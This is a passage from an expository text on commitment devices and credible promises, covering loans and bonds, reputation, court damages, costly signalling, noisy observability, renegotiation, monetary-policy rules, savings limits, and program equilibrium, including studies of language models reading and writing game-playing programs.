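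People often cooperate in such games, at least until near the end. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues offered an explanation based on each player's doubts about the other. Suppose there are just two loans, and Ann thinks 70% of borrowers would repay out of honesty. That is above the two thirds she needs, so she is willing to lend. A cheat who keeps the first loan gains 30 at once, but Ann then knows he is a cheat and refuses him the second. If he repays the first loan and keeps the second, he gains 15 now and 30 next month, which is at least as good for him if his δ is at least one half. Everyone then repays the first loan, and the cheats reveal themselves on the second. Ann learns nothing from the first repayment, and still thinks there is a 70% chance that the borrower is honest.

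Ben can escape his record if he can come back next month under another name and Ann lends to strangers. She could charge each new borrower a joining fee. Ben would then gain 15 now by cheating but have to pay the fee again next month, so the fee has to be at least 15/δ to deter him, or 16.7 if δ is 0.9. Honest newcomers also have to pay the fee, but only once.

### What other lenders hear

Many borrowers never deal with the same lender twice, but they may care what the next one has heard. Suppose Ben borrows from a different person each month. If he cheats, there is a chance h that word gets round and nobody lends to him again. Otherwise nobody finds out. He keeps his word when

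h × 15δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 15

This is the same as the bond condition, except that gossip replaces the holder's inspection and all the borrower's later loans replace the bond. If δ is 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of exposure is enough to deter a breach. If δ is 0.6, the chance has to be two thirds.

Raub distinguishes two ways that information about a borrower's conduct supports trust. Lenders can use it to decide whom to avoid, and a borrower who expects lenders to hear about his conduct has a reason to behave well. The second works even on a borrower known to be selfish, but only while he has enough future business to lose.

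### Courts and damages

Ann and Ben could also sign a contract that a court will enforce. Courts usually set damages that leave the promisee as well off as if the promise had been kept, which for Ann means 15. If Ben cheats and then pays her 15, he has 15 left, the same as if he had repaid, so even damages he is certain to pay only remove his gain from cheating. If Ann has a 75% chance of winning and collecting, he expects to pay 11.25, so he cheats.

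Damages of 20 would solve this problem, but as Laibson noted, American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties of this kind. Ben also has to believe that Ann would sue. If each side pays its own lawyer and hers would cost more than 11.25, she would do better to write off the loan.

Lawyers and economists have defended the limit on damages because some promises are worth breaking. Suppose Ben agrees to sell Ann a table for 15 that is worth 20 to her, and before she pays, a stranger offers him 40. If he sells to the stranger and pays Ann 5 in damages, she is as well off as if she had bought the table, and he is 20 better off. A penalty of 50 would make him deliver the table to Ann, unless she agreed to release him for a smaller payment. This argument doesn't apply to the original loan, because cheating there only moves money from Ann to Ben.

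Legal enforcement and reputation can each make up for the other's weakness. If Ben expects to pay damages of 11.25, he will repay as long as cheating would also cost him later business worth 3.75. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) argued that companies govern most of their dealings through their own arrangements, which he called private ordering, and that economists had relied too much on the assumption that courts settle disputes well and cheaply. He drew on the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1931 that a contract gives two parties a rough framework, which rarely matches how they really work together, and something to appeal to when the relationship breaks down.

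Sometimes both kinds of protection are weak. Shotts (2015) modelled a company deciding whether to invest in a country where the government could later seize the returns. The usual solutions are hard to apply because the government is sovereign and many politicians have short time horizons. A minister who expects to leave office soon is in much the same position as Ben with his last loan.

### Paying in advance or paying on breach

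Ben could try to show that he is serious by spending money he will never get back. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this kind of signal with one that penalises the sender only if they fail to follow through. In his account of governments, a leader sinks costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops. She ties her hands by making a commitment that will lose her support at home if she doesn't honour it.

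Sinking costs does not work at all in the single loan. If Ben burns 12 in front of Ann, he is 12 poorer whether he repays or cheats, so cheating still brings him 15 more. Burning the money also doesn't show that he is honest. An honest borrower gains 15 from the loan and would burn up to 15 to get it, but a cheat gains 30 and would burn up to 30.

A sunk cost can show a lender which borrowers will repay if those borrowers have more to gain from the loans than the ones who won't. For example, two men each hope to borrow from Ann every month, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. The patient one will always repay, and his loans are worth 150 to him. The impatient one will take 30 from the first loan and disappear. If Ann lends only to people who have spent 40 on a shopfront, the patient borrower will spend it and the impatient one won't. The spending doesn't change either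 man's intentions, but it lets Ann tell them apart.

A bond of 20 with certain detection changes intentions, because a borrower who would have cheated now does better by repaying. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reads Fearon's distinction similarly, treating tied hands as commitment and sunk costs as signalling. Commitment and signalling are harder to separate when the penalty is too small to change everyone's behaviour. A leader who would probably back down has more to fear from a public pledge than one who would fight, so a leader's willingness to make the pledge is also evidence that she would fight.

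In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war, since a leader who has made backing down worse for herself is more likely to fight if the other side challenges her. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising troops is both kinds of signal at once. A government has to pay for it whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible.

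Ben's bond doesn't quite fit either of Fearon's categories, because he hands it over in advance and gets it back if he performs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls such costs reducible and adds a fourth type, instalment costs, which the sender will pay over time whatever she does. Quek tested all four types on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened war unless another withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person learned that the threat carried one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

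| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunk: paid already and never returned | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: due only if the country backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment: paid over time, whatever the country does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: paid already, returned if the country acts | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost raised credibility only when the country would get it back by acting. This is odd, because the country has the same reason to act whether it would lose 2 by backing down or recover 2 by acting. People may find a payment more convincing when the country has already made it.

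The scores in the first column also differ a lot, although none of those threats cost anything, so the wording alone must have affected the answers. This makes comparisons within a row more reliable than comparisons between rows. The participants were judging a threat between two imaginary countries and had nothing at stake, so a lender risking her own money might respond differently.

### Promises and threats

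If Ben's promise persuades Ann to lend, he has to pay her 15. Her threat never to lend again persuades him to repay, and as long as it does, she loses nothing by making it. In general, people have to carry out a promise when it works, but a threat only when it fails. Ben therefore has a reason not to promise more than he needs to. Someone who is confident that a threat will work has less reason to limit it, and may threaten harm far out of proportion to what she wants.

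Reiter argues that governments avoid tying their hands because a failed threat can do enormous harm, contrary to what most scholars of international relations have believed since Schelling. An alliance treaty is both a promise to the ally and a threat to the ally's enemies, and a government that could not get out of one might have to fight a war it badly wanted to avoid. He says governments therefore make flexible commitments, and his evidence comes mainly from the crises of the Cold War. If he is right, Fearon's model may be better at describing what tied hands would achieve than what governments usually do.

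Williamson thought that credible commitments generally make trade more efficient, whereas moves to pre-empt a rival are commonly antisocial. The same device can serve either purpose, so the difference lies in what the commitment is for. Suppose Carl threatens to smash Ann's shop window, which would cost her 10 to replace, unless she pays him 6. Smashing it would gain him nothing and involve trouble and risk that he would pay 1 to avoid. He would walk away if she refused, so she refuses.

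Suppose Carl deposits a bond of 2 with an accomplice, who will keep it if Ann refuses to pay and the window is still unbroken the next day. If the accomplice is certain to check, Carl would lose 2 by walking away and only 1 by smashing the window. This makes his threat credible by the same rule as Ben's promise, and Ann does better to pay 6 than to lose 10. Ben's bond made possible a loan that created a gain of 20, whereas Carl's only moves 6 from Ann to him.

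A court would enforce Ben's contract but not Carl's. But Carl doesn't need a court if he has a reliable accomplice or wants to protect his reputation for smashing windows. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), raises the same concern about AI systems. It recommends enabling them to make commitments so that they can cooperate, and warns that some of the abilities needed for cooperation are closely related to those needed for coercion.

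Ann could respond by lodging a bond of her own, forfeiting 5 if she ever pays an extortionist. Giving in to Carl would then cost her 11, and replacing the window costs only 10, so she would rather lose the window. If Carl learns of her bond before he makes his threat, he has no reason to make it. If each lodges a bond without knowing about the other's, Carl smashes the window, Ann pays to replace it, and neither gains anything.

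## Being seen to be bound, and staying bound

Ann's bond against paying extortionists stops Carl only if he learns of it before he makes his threat and believes that she can't get out of it. The same two conditions applied to the bet that Schelling's house buyer made.

### An imperfect view

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when the other side sees a commitment almost perfectly. In his example, two players each choose S or C, named after Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists whose models of competing companies the game imitates. The first mover's payoff is listed first.

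| | Second mover plays S | Second mover plays C |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| First mover plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| First mover plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two players choose at the same time, the first does better with C whatever the second does. She expects this and plays C too, so each gets 4. If he moves first and she sees his choice, her best response is to copy him, since she gets 2 instead of 1 after S and 4 instead of 3 after C. He is then choosing between 5 from S and 4 from C, so he plays S and gains 1 by committing to it.

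Suppose instead that she learns of his move from a report that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he has played S, she will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. He could then switch to C and collect 6, so the outcome in which he is sure to play S is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. If she expects C and ignores the reports, he does best to play C, and that is an equilibrium. However rare the errors are, it is the only one in pure strategies (those that leave nothing to chance). Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

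Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out strategies in which players randomise. If the report is wrong with a small probability ε, there is also an equilibrium in which the first mover plays S with probability 1 − ε. The second mover always plays S after a report of S, and after a report of C she plays S with probability

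(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

When ε is 1%, he plays S 99% of the time. A report of C is then as likely to be a mistake as to be true, so she is willing to respond either way. She plays S after 49% of such reports, which makes him indifferent between his two moves. He earns 4.99 on average, almost the full 5, and still earns 4.88 when the error rate is 10%. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that this kind of equilibrium exists for Bagwell's payoffs as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time.

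The game has a third equilibrium, in which he plays S with probability ε, so theory alone doesn't settle what will happen. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a way of choosing between equilibria, which favours the one with high commitment. By contrast, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) modelled players who adapt by learning or evolution, and found that almost all the processes it tried could lead to the equilibrium in which the first mover has no advantage.

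Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a similar game for money, never with the same partner twice. First movers wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope. The experimenters wrote a report of that choice on the outside, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the report was true.

| Chance of a wrong report | First movers who played S in round one | In the last round |
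|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Second movers mostly believed the reports. After a report of S they played C in only 16 of 212 cases, and first movers learned that committing was to their advantage. Experienced first movers thus kept most of the advantage that they should lose according to Bagwell's argument. But someone who commits only once is more like the players in round one, and with a 10% error rate only 10 of those 31 first movers played S. Huck and Müller also caution that the advantage might shrink if players had more than two actions.

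### Buying a release

Suppose that Ben's bond is worth 20 and goes to charity if he doesn't repay, unless Ann releases him. This may not hold Ben to his promise, even though Ann wants her money. Once he has kept the 30, she would get nothing from the forfeit, so he can offer her 5 to release him. She is better off accepting, and he ends up with 25 instead of the 15 he would have gained by repaying. Even if she holds out for 10, half the value of the bond, he ends up with 20. If the forfeited bond goes to Ann, however, she will want at least 20 to release him, which would leave him with no more than 10, so he repays.

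Renegotiation, in which the parties to a contract agree to change its terms, can undermine many commitment devices. These devices deter a breach with the threat of something wasteful, but once the breach has happened, the people involved can gain by avoiding the waste.

This bargaining example is adapted from Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. Dan has 4 and can offer Eve either 1 or 3. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Eve would accept 1, so Dan offers 1. Now suppose she first signs a contract to pay 2 to an outsider, Gus, if she accepts 1. Accepting 1 would then leave her 1 worse off than refusing. If Dan knows about the contract and believes it will stay in force, he offers 3.

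But if Dan offers 1 anyway and Eve refuses, she and Gus get nothing. They do better to cancel the contract, take the 1 and share it. Dan can foresee this, so he has no reason to offer more. Gerratana and Koçkesen point out that contracts with third parties have no strategic effect when nothing hinders renegotiation.

Eve can solve the problem if Gus never finds out what Dan offered. For a small fee, Gus agrees to pay her 1.50 if she refuses Dan's offer, whatever it is. She would now refuse an offer of 1 but still accept 3. If Dan offers 1, she would like Gus to pay her 0.70 to accept it, which would leave her with 1.70 and save Gus 0.80. But she would also like the 0.70 if Dan had offered 3 and she was going to accept anyway. If Gus thinks the offer was probably 3, he turns her down and the original contract stands, which makes her commitment to refuse 1 credible. Gerratana and Koçkesen show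 that this works in some games but not in others.

An informed party can create the same kind of obstacle. In a 1988 model by Dewatripont, which Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, a company signs a contract with its labour union to deter a rival from entering the market. The company and the union can renegotiate once the rival has entered, but by then the company has learned something about its own position that the union doesn't know. This makes new terms harder to agree on, so the original contract can still keep the rival out.

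### Secret terms for a delegate

Eve could also send a lawyer to bargain for her and announce that he will owe her 2 if he accepts an offer of 1. But she can privately promise the lawyer that she won't collect. That promise costs her nothing if Dan offers 3, and it gains her 1 if he offers 1. Dan therefore has good reason to suspect she has made it, so the announced terms no longer persuade him.

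Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a delegate's contract does not commit anyone when the other side cannot see it, provided that everybody knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, and that the delegate and employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, sending a delegate leads to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as playing the game oneself.

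Katz thought these conditions typically fail. For example, an employer who can't see how hard her salesman works may have to pay him a commission, which may lead him to bargain differently than she would. A customer can predict this without seeing the contract. The employer also has less reason to cancel the commission secretly, because she needs it to make him work.

Public contract terms may still have some effect even when the parties can secretly change them. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, modelled two employers whose privately informed agents play a game on their behalf. In their model, whether announcing a contract has any effect depends on how each agent's best action changes with the other's, and on whether the rival's actions directly help or harm the employer.

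### A promisor who can rewrite the rule

Eve needs somebody's agreement to change her contract, but a government that promises low inflation can usually change its policy alone. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this freedom can make everyone worse off, even when the government wants exactly what the public wants.

In their main example, unemployment depends on how far inflation departs from what people expected:

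u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, x inflation, xᵉ expected inflation, and λ a positive number. Such a relationship can arise because companies and workers agree on wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and companies hire more people.

As an invented example, let u* be 5% and λ be 1, and suppose everyone agrees that the harm done in a year is x² + 4u. Once people have formed their expectations, each extra point of inflation reduces unemployment by a point. The government therefore does best to set inflation at 2%, whatever people expect.

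| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Harm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 28 |

If people believed a promise of zero inflation, the government would break it and reduce the harm from 20 to 16. People can work this out, so they expect 2% inflation. The government then produces 2%, and the harm is 24, with unemployment no lower than if the government had been unable to inflate. Keeping the promise anyway would make matters worse, because nobody believed it.

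Kydland and Prescott found the same pattern elsewhere. A government may want nobody to build on a flood plain, but once the houses are there it will protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build. A government might also like to tax away oil companies' "excessive" profits, since the tax can't affect wells already drilled, but companies that expect such a tax will drill fewer wells in future.

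As a remedy, they proposed simple rules that people could easily understand, so that any departure would be obvious, and procedures that made the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For instance, they suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. In the inflation example, the delay would give people time to adjust their wages before a new rule began, so the government would gain nothing by abandoning zero inflation.

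Many governments have instead delegated monetary policy to an independent central bank. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's own measure of harm is x² + u, she chooses inflation of 0.5%. People expect that, and the harm by the public's measure is 20.25 instead of 24. A banker who cared only about inflation would choose zero, and the harm would fall to 20. But Rogoff also saw that when something unexpected, such as a jump in oil prices, forces a choice between inflation and unemployment, a banker who is more averse to inflation does less to protect jobs than the public would want.

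Delegation also leaves the government able to interfere. A legislature can repeal the law that made the bank independent, and a president can choose a more compliant governor when the current one's term ends. Private pressure on the governor works much like Eve's secret promise to her lawyer. As Bennett McCallum argued in 1995, delegation by itself moves the problem from the bank to the government that has to respect the bank's independence. Delegation still helps if repeal is slow and public, because people can then revise their expectations before the government gains anything.

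Reputation may also help. Suppose that people expect zero inflation until the government breaks its promise, and 2% for ever after. Breaking the promise reduces harm by 4 this year and adds 4 in every later year, so the government keeps its word if its discount factor is at least one half. The factor may be lower than that if the government expects to lose the next election.

### The cost of being bound

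A strict rule can harm the person it binds if circumstances change. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) asked how much freedom a present-biased saver should leave herself when she doesn't yet know how badly she will need money.

Here is an invented case of their model. Omar has 90 to spend over two months. Looking ahead, he values spending c in the first month and k in the second at

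θ ln c + ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The number θ measures how much he needs money in the first month, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Only Omar learns what it is. When the first month comes, his present bias leads him to give the second month's spending only 0.8 of its proper weight.

| Need (θ) | Spending he would plan in advance | Spending if he is free | Spending if he must save at least 40 |
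|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 59 | 50 |

If he spends 50, an onlooker can't tell whether he is giving in to present bias or has a need that justifies it. But he would never plan to spend more than 54, even for the greatest possible need, so he loses nothing by forbidding himself to do so. The best limit is lower, at 50, because his θ averages 1.25 in the months when that limit binds, and 50 is what he would have planned for that θ. He could impose the limit by putting 40 in an account that stays locked until the second month.

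The rule is a compromise, since Omar still overspends in ordinary months and has too little in the worst ones. Amador and colleagues proved that a minimum level of saving is nevertheless the best device of this kind if the distribution of needs meets a certain condition, which many common distributions do. The minimum rises as present bias gets stronger. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of Amador and colleagues' other results and showed that the best contract can require a saver to throw money away when her need is greatest. This can take the form of a fine for early withdrawal, which lets her reach her money in an emergency but discourages her from doing so at other times.

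Governments face a similar choice when they limit their own spending. Halac and Yared point out that a fiscal constitution cannot spell out what to do in every situation, so it may be best to leave some discretion even to a government that is inclined to overspend.

If someone else could verify Omar's need, he could sign a contract that set the right amount for each θ, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. An escape clause applies this idea to a few events that an outsider can check, as the exceptions in the Green Bank's locked accounts did.

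An escape clause would let Ben keep his bond if, say, a flood destroyed his business, but it would also give him an excuse to use when he cheats. If the holder of a bond of 20 catches every failure to repay but accepts a share e of false excuses, cheating costs Ben 20(1 − e) on average. The bond stops deterring him once more than a quarter of false excuses succeed. A clause is therefore safer if it names an event that Ben cannot fake or cause.

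### What a referee can check

Somebody, whom we'll call the referee, has to decide whether Ben has kept his promise and whether an excuse is genuine. Even when both parties know the truth, a court or a bondholder can act only on what they can show. Gerratana and Koçkesen note that a contract may have to leave out an action that both parties saw because neither could prove it to anyone else.

Employers often have this problem. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) studied jobs in which no court can verify how well an employee has worked, so neither side can enforce a contract to pay by results. They found that an informal agreement can still hold if the two keep dealing with each other, but only if the job is worth more to them together than their alternatives, because otherwise neither has anything to lose when the relationship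 ends.

A referee may also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that she punishes a cheat with probability q and an honest borrower with probability r. Cheating then raises Ben's expected loss by only (q − r) times the bond, so a bond of B keeps him honest when

(q − r)B ≥ 15

If q is 0.8 and r is 0.2, the bond has to be at least 25. An honest Ben will post it, since he expects to lose 5 of it and gain 15 from the loan. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.4, the bond has to be at least 150, and an honest borrower will refuse because he would expect to lose 60 of it. A bond deters nobody if the referee punishes cheats and honest borrowers equally often. For a bond to deter cheating and still be worth posting, the referee must be at least twice as likely to punish a cheat as an honest borrower.

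The person who holds a forfeit may also be reluctant to enforce it or tempted to keep it. Paying her a fixed fee instead removes the temptation but gives her little reason to look carefully. She could post a bond of her own, but someone would then have to judge her work. Programs that rely on outside data feeds or mediators have the same problem.

Even an honest and accurate referee can check only whether the contract's terms were met. The computer at the company gym recorded that a member had logged in, but not whether she had exercised. A smoker who knows the date of a nicotine test can stop shortly beforehand and start again afterwards, so Giné and colleagues' surprise test after twelve months is more informative than the one that decided who lost their deposits.

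A promise can do harm when it is tied to a measure that captures only part of the goal. Suppose that Ben promises to spend ten hours on a report for Ann, and that its value to her is his hours of writing multiplied by his hours of checking. Without a bond, he would spend five hours on each, for a value of 25. Ann can verify only the report's length, so she asks for a bond that he forfeits unless the report reaches a length that takes eight hours to write. That leaves two hours for checking, and the value falls to 16. Ben has kept his promise in full, and a larger bond would not help.

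Monetary policy has the same problem. Kydland and Prescott thought that, until economists understood the business cycle, increasing the money supply at a constant rate would be safer than actively managing it. Such a rule is easy to check. But during the 1980s the link between the money supply and prices became unreliable in several countries, so a central bank could have followed the rule and still failed to keep prices stable. An inflation target is closer to what the public wants, but oil prices and other events outside the bank's control also affect inflation, so a missed target does not prove that the bank broke its promise.

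## Conditional promises and programs that read each other

Ann had nothing to promise in the loan, because she finished her part before Ben began his. When two people act at the same time, each needs a reason to trust the other. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a book that is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other person. They agree to swap by post, and each must decide whether to send their book before knowing what the other has done. Ann's payoff comes first in the table.

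| | Ben sends | Ben keeps |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Ann sends | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann is better off by 1 if she keeps her book, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both keep their books and end with 1 each, although swapping would have given them 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, keeping the book) whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

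Suppose Ann posts a large bond that she forfeits unless she sends her book. Ben now knows that her book is coming, so he can get 3 by keeping his or 2 by sending it. He keeps it, so Ann's credible promise leaves her with 0, which is worse than if she had promised nothing.

Ann does better by committing to send her book if and only if Ben sends his. Ben then gets 2 if he sends his book and 1 if he keeps it, so he sends it. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, one player making such a commitment is enough to solve the dilemma. The commitment combines a threat to keep her book if Ben keeps his with a promise to send it if he sends his. The threat needs no backing, since Ann would rather keep her book anyway, but the promise does, because once Ben's book has arrived she gains 1 by keeping hers as well. She also has to be able to wait for his parcel before sending hers, or have someone who can wait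 act for her.

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments by whether they need the consent of others and whether they are conditional. A single party can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one takes effect only when several parties consent. Either can be unconditional, or conditional on events or on what others do. Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because they often require only a step that is hard to reverse. Unilateral, conditional ones can achieve more but are harder to construct, since they bind a person to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in society are multilateral, as legal contracts are.

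Several unilateral promises can also together form a multilateral one. One example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise. A state can therefore join early without risking being the only one to change its rules.

### Two promises that wait for each other

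Suppose Ben makes the same promise as Ann, so that each will send a book if and only if the other does. Both keep their word if both send a book, but also if neither does, and the wording of the promises doesn't determine which will happen. If each waits for the other's book to arrive first, neither will send one.

Other pairs of promises contradict each other. If Ann promises to do whatever Ben does, and Ben promises to do the opposite of whatever Ann does, they can't both keep their word.

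The states' compact avoids this problem because each state's promise depends on what other states have signed, not on how they later vote. Each state can read the signatures before anybody has to act. Computer programs can do something similar, because a program is both a set of instructions and text that another program can read. If Ann and Ben each leave the decision to a program, Ann's program can respond to the text of Ben's, which is fixed before either program runs.

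### A program that looks for its own copy

The economist Preston McAfee described a program of this kind in 1984. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit a 1988 article by Howard with introducing the general idea, and Moshe Tennenholtz with developing it formally in 2004. In Tennenholtz's version, the game has three steps:

1. Each player writes a program and hands it in.
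2. Each program receives the text of both programs.
3. Both programs run, and each returns an action, which its player has to take.

Suppose Ann and Ben both hand in this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, send the book. Otherwise, keep it." The texts match, so both programs send, and each player gets 2.

If Ben hands in any other program, the texts no longer match, so Ann's program keeps her book whatever his does. He then gets 1 if his program keeps his book and 0 if it sends it, both less than the 2 he gets when the texts match. The same holds for Ann, so neither can gain by changing only their own program. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium. These programs also avoid the circularity, because comparing two texts always finishes.

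This works without a bond, a court or any future dealings between the players. But Ann and Ben must not be able to overrule their programs or replace them after the first step. The old result is also still possible. If Ben hands in a program that always keeps his book, Ann can't get more than 1, so two such programs are also an equilibrium.

### Which bargain to strike

Programs can support many agreements besides an even swap. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in any two-person game, conditional commitments can support every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach the payoffs through some combination of the game's outcomes. Each player must also get at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did, which is 1 in the book swap. The commitments are voluntary, since either player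 can still play the original game without one.

For example, Ann could write a program that runs a lottery if Ben's program matches it. There is a 60% chance that both send their books and a 40% chance that only Ben sends his. Ann gets 2.4 on average and Ben gets 1.2. Ben would get at most 1 by handing in any other program, so two copies of this unfair program are an equilibrium. Two copies of its mirror image, which favours Ben, are also an equilibrium.

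The theorem doesn't predict which of these agreements the players will reach. If Ann hands in the lottery that favours her and Ben hands in the one that favours him, the texts differ and each gets 1. If Ann can publish her program first and can't withdraw it, Ben does best to copy it and accept 1.2. As with Schelling's house buyer and seller, each side then gains by being the first to commit.

### Programs that differ by a comma

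If Ben's program contains one extra comma, Ann's program keeps her book, even though the two programs would otherwise behave identically. People who write their programs separately are very unlikely to produce the same text. Oesterheld (2018) called Tennenholtz's equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice for this sort of reason in *Robust program equilibrium*. It would be better if Ann's program could respond to how Ben's program behaves, however he wrote it.

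If Ann's program runs Ben's to see what it will do, and Ben's does the same with Ann's, neither will ever finish, because each run starts another. Tennenholtz prevented this by allowing only programs without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows more general programs but lowers a player's payoff according to how much computing time is used.

Oesterheld's solution adds a small element of chance. With probability ε, Ann's program cooperates without looking at Ben's. Otherwise, it simulates Ben's program and copies its choice. Suppose Ben's program follows the same rule and ε is 5%. Each run then has a one-in-twenty chance of ending the chain, so a chain contains 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the first. Two such programs therefore always cooperate, even if their texts differ.

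The drawback is that Ann's program sometimes cooperates with a cheat. If Ben's program always keeps his book, hers still sends a book 5% of the time, so he gets 1.1 on average, compared with 2 if he cooperated. He would do better by cheating only if ε were more than one half.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. If ε is 5%, each run then starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow instead of dying out. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that the method doesn't work well for more than two players for this reason.

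Another approach replaces simulation with proof. Ann's program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that Ben's will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each again seems to be waiting for the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier result.

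The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can establish that if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs will cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The text of the programs is enough to prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and both programs find it.

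A program like this is cautious, because it cooperates only when it has proof that the other will too. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when it meets a trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length. So either both programs find the proof they are looking for, or neither does. If both did, the cautious program would have proved that the trusting one cooperates, but the trusting one would defect. That is impossible if the system proves only true statements, so neither finds a proof. The cautious program therefore defects and the trusting one cooperates, which in the book swap would leave the trusting program's owner with 0.

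These searches would take far too long to run, so the researchers had to prove what the programs would do. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof, and separate software checked them.

### Language models as readers and writers

Before language models, programs were poor at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code. The three most successful ignored it and played at random. A language model can read a program it has never seen and estimate what it will do, although the estimate can be wrong.

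In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how often language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, removed comments and revealing program names, and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the programs, and about 84% when every other name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that involve chance.

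An accuracy of 88% would be enough for the book swap if mistakes were equally common in both directions. If Ben's program sends his book, Ann's sends hers 88% of the time, and he gets 1.76 on average. If his program keeps it, Ann's still sends hers 12% of the time, and he gets 1.24. Ben does at least as well by sending his book as long as Ann's program is right about his at least three quarters of the time. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to deceive a language model, and Ben would have good reason to write his that way.

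Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code while it ran. Afterwards, each agent saw the opponent's program and wrote a new one, until it had written ten. The game was either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and can harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

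The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of these ten contests and much less in later ones. The agents still responded to the code they had read when they wrote new programs. Another model, GPT-4o, judged only about 10% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple programs that used the opponent's past moves to reward cooperation and punish defection. This is closer to Ann's monthly loans than to a single swap. The experiment shows that models can write programs that reciprocate, but it doesn't show that they would find Tennenholtz's solution in a game played once.

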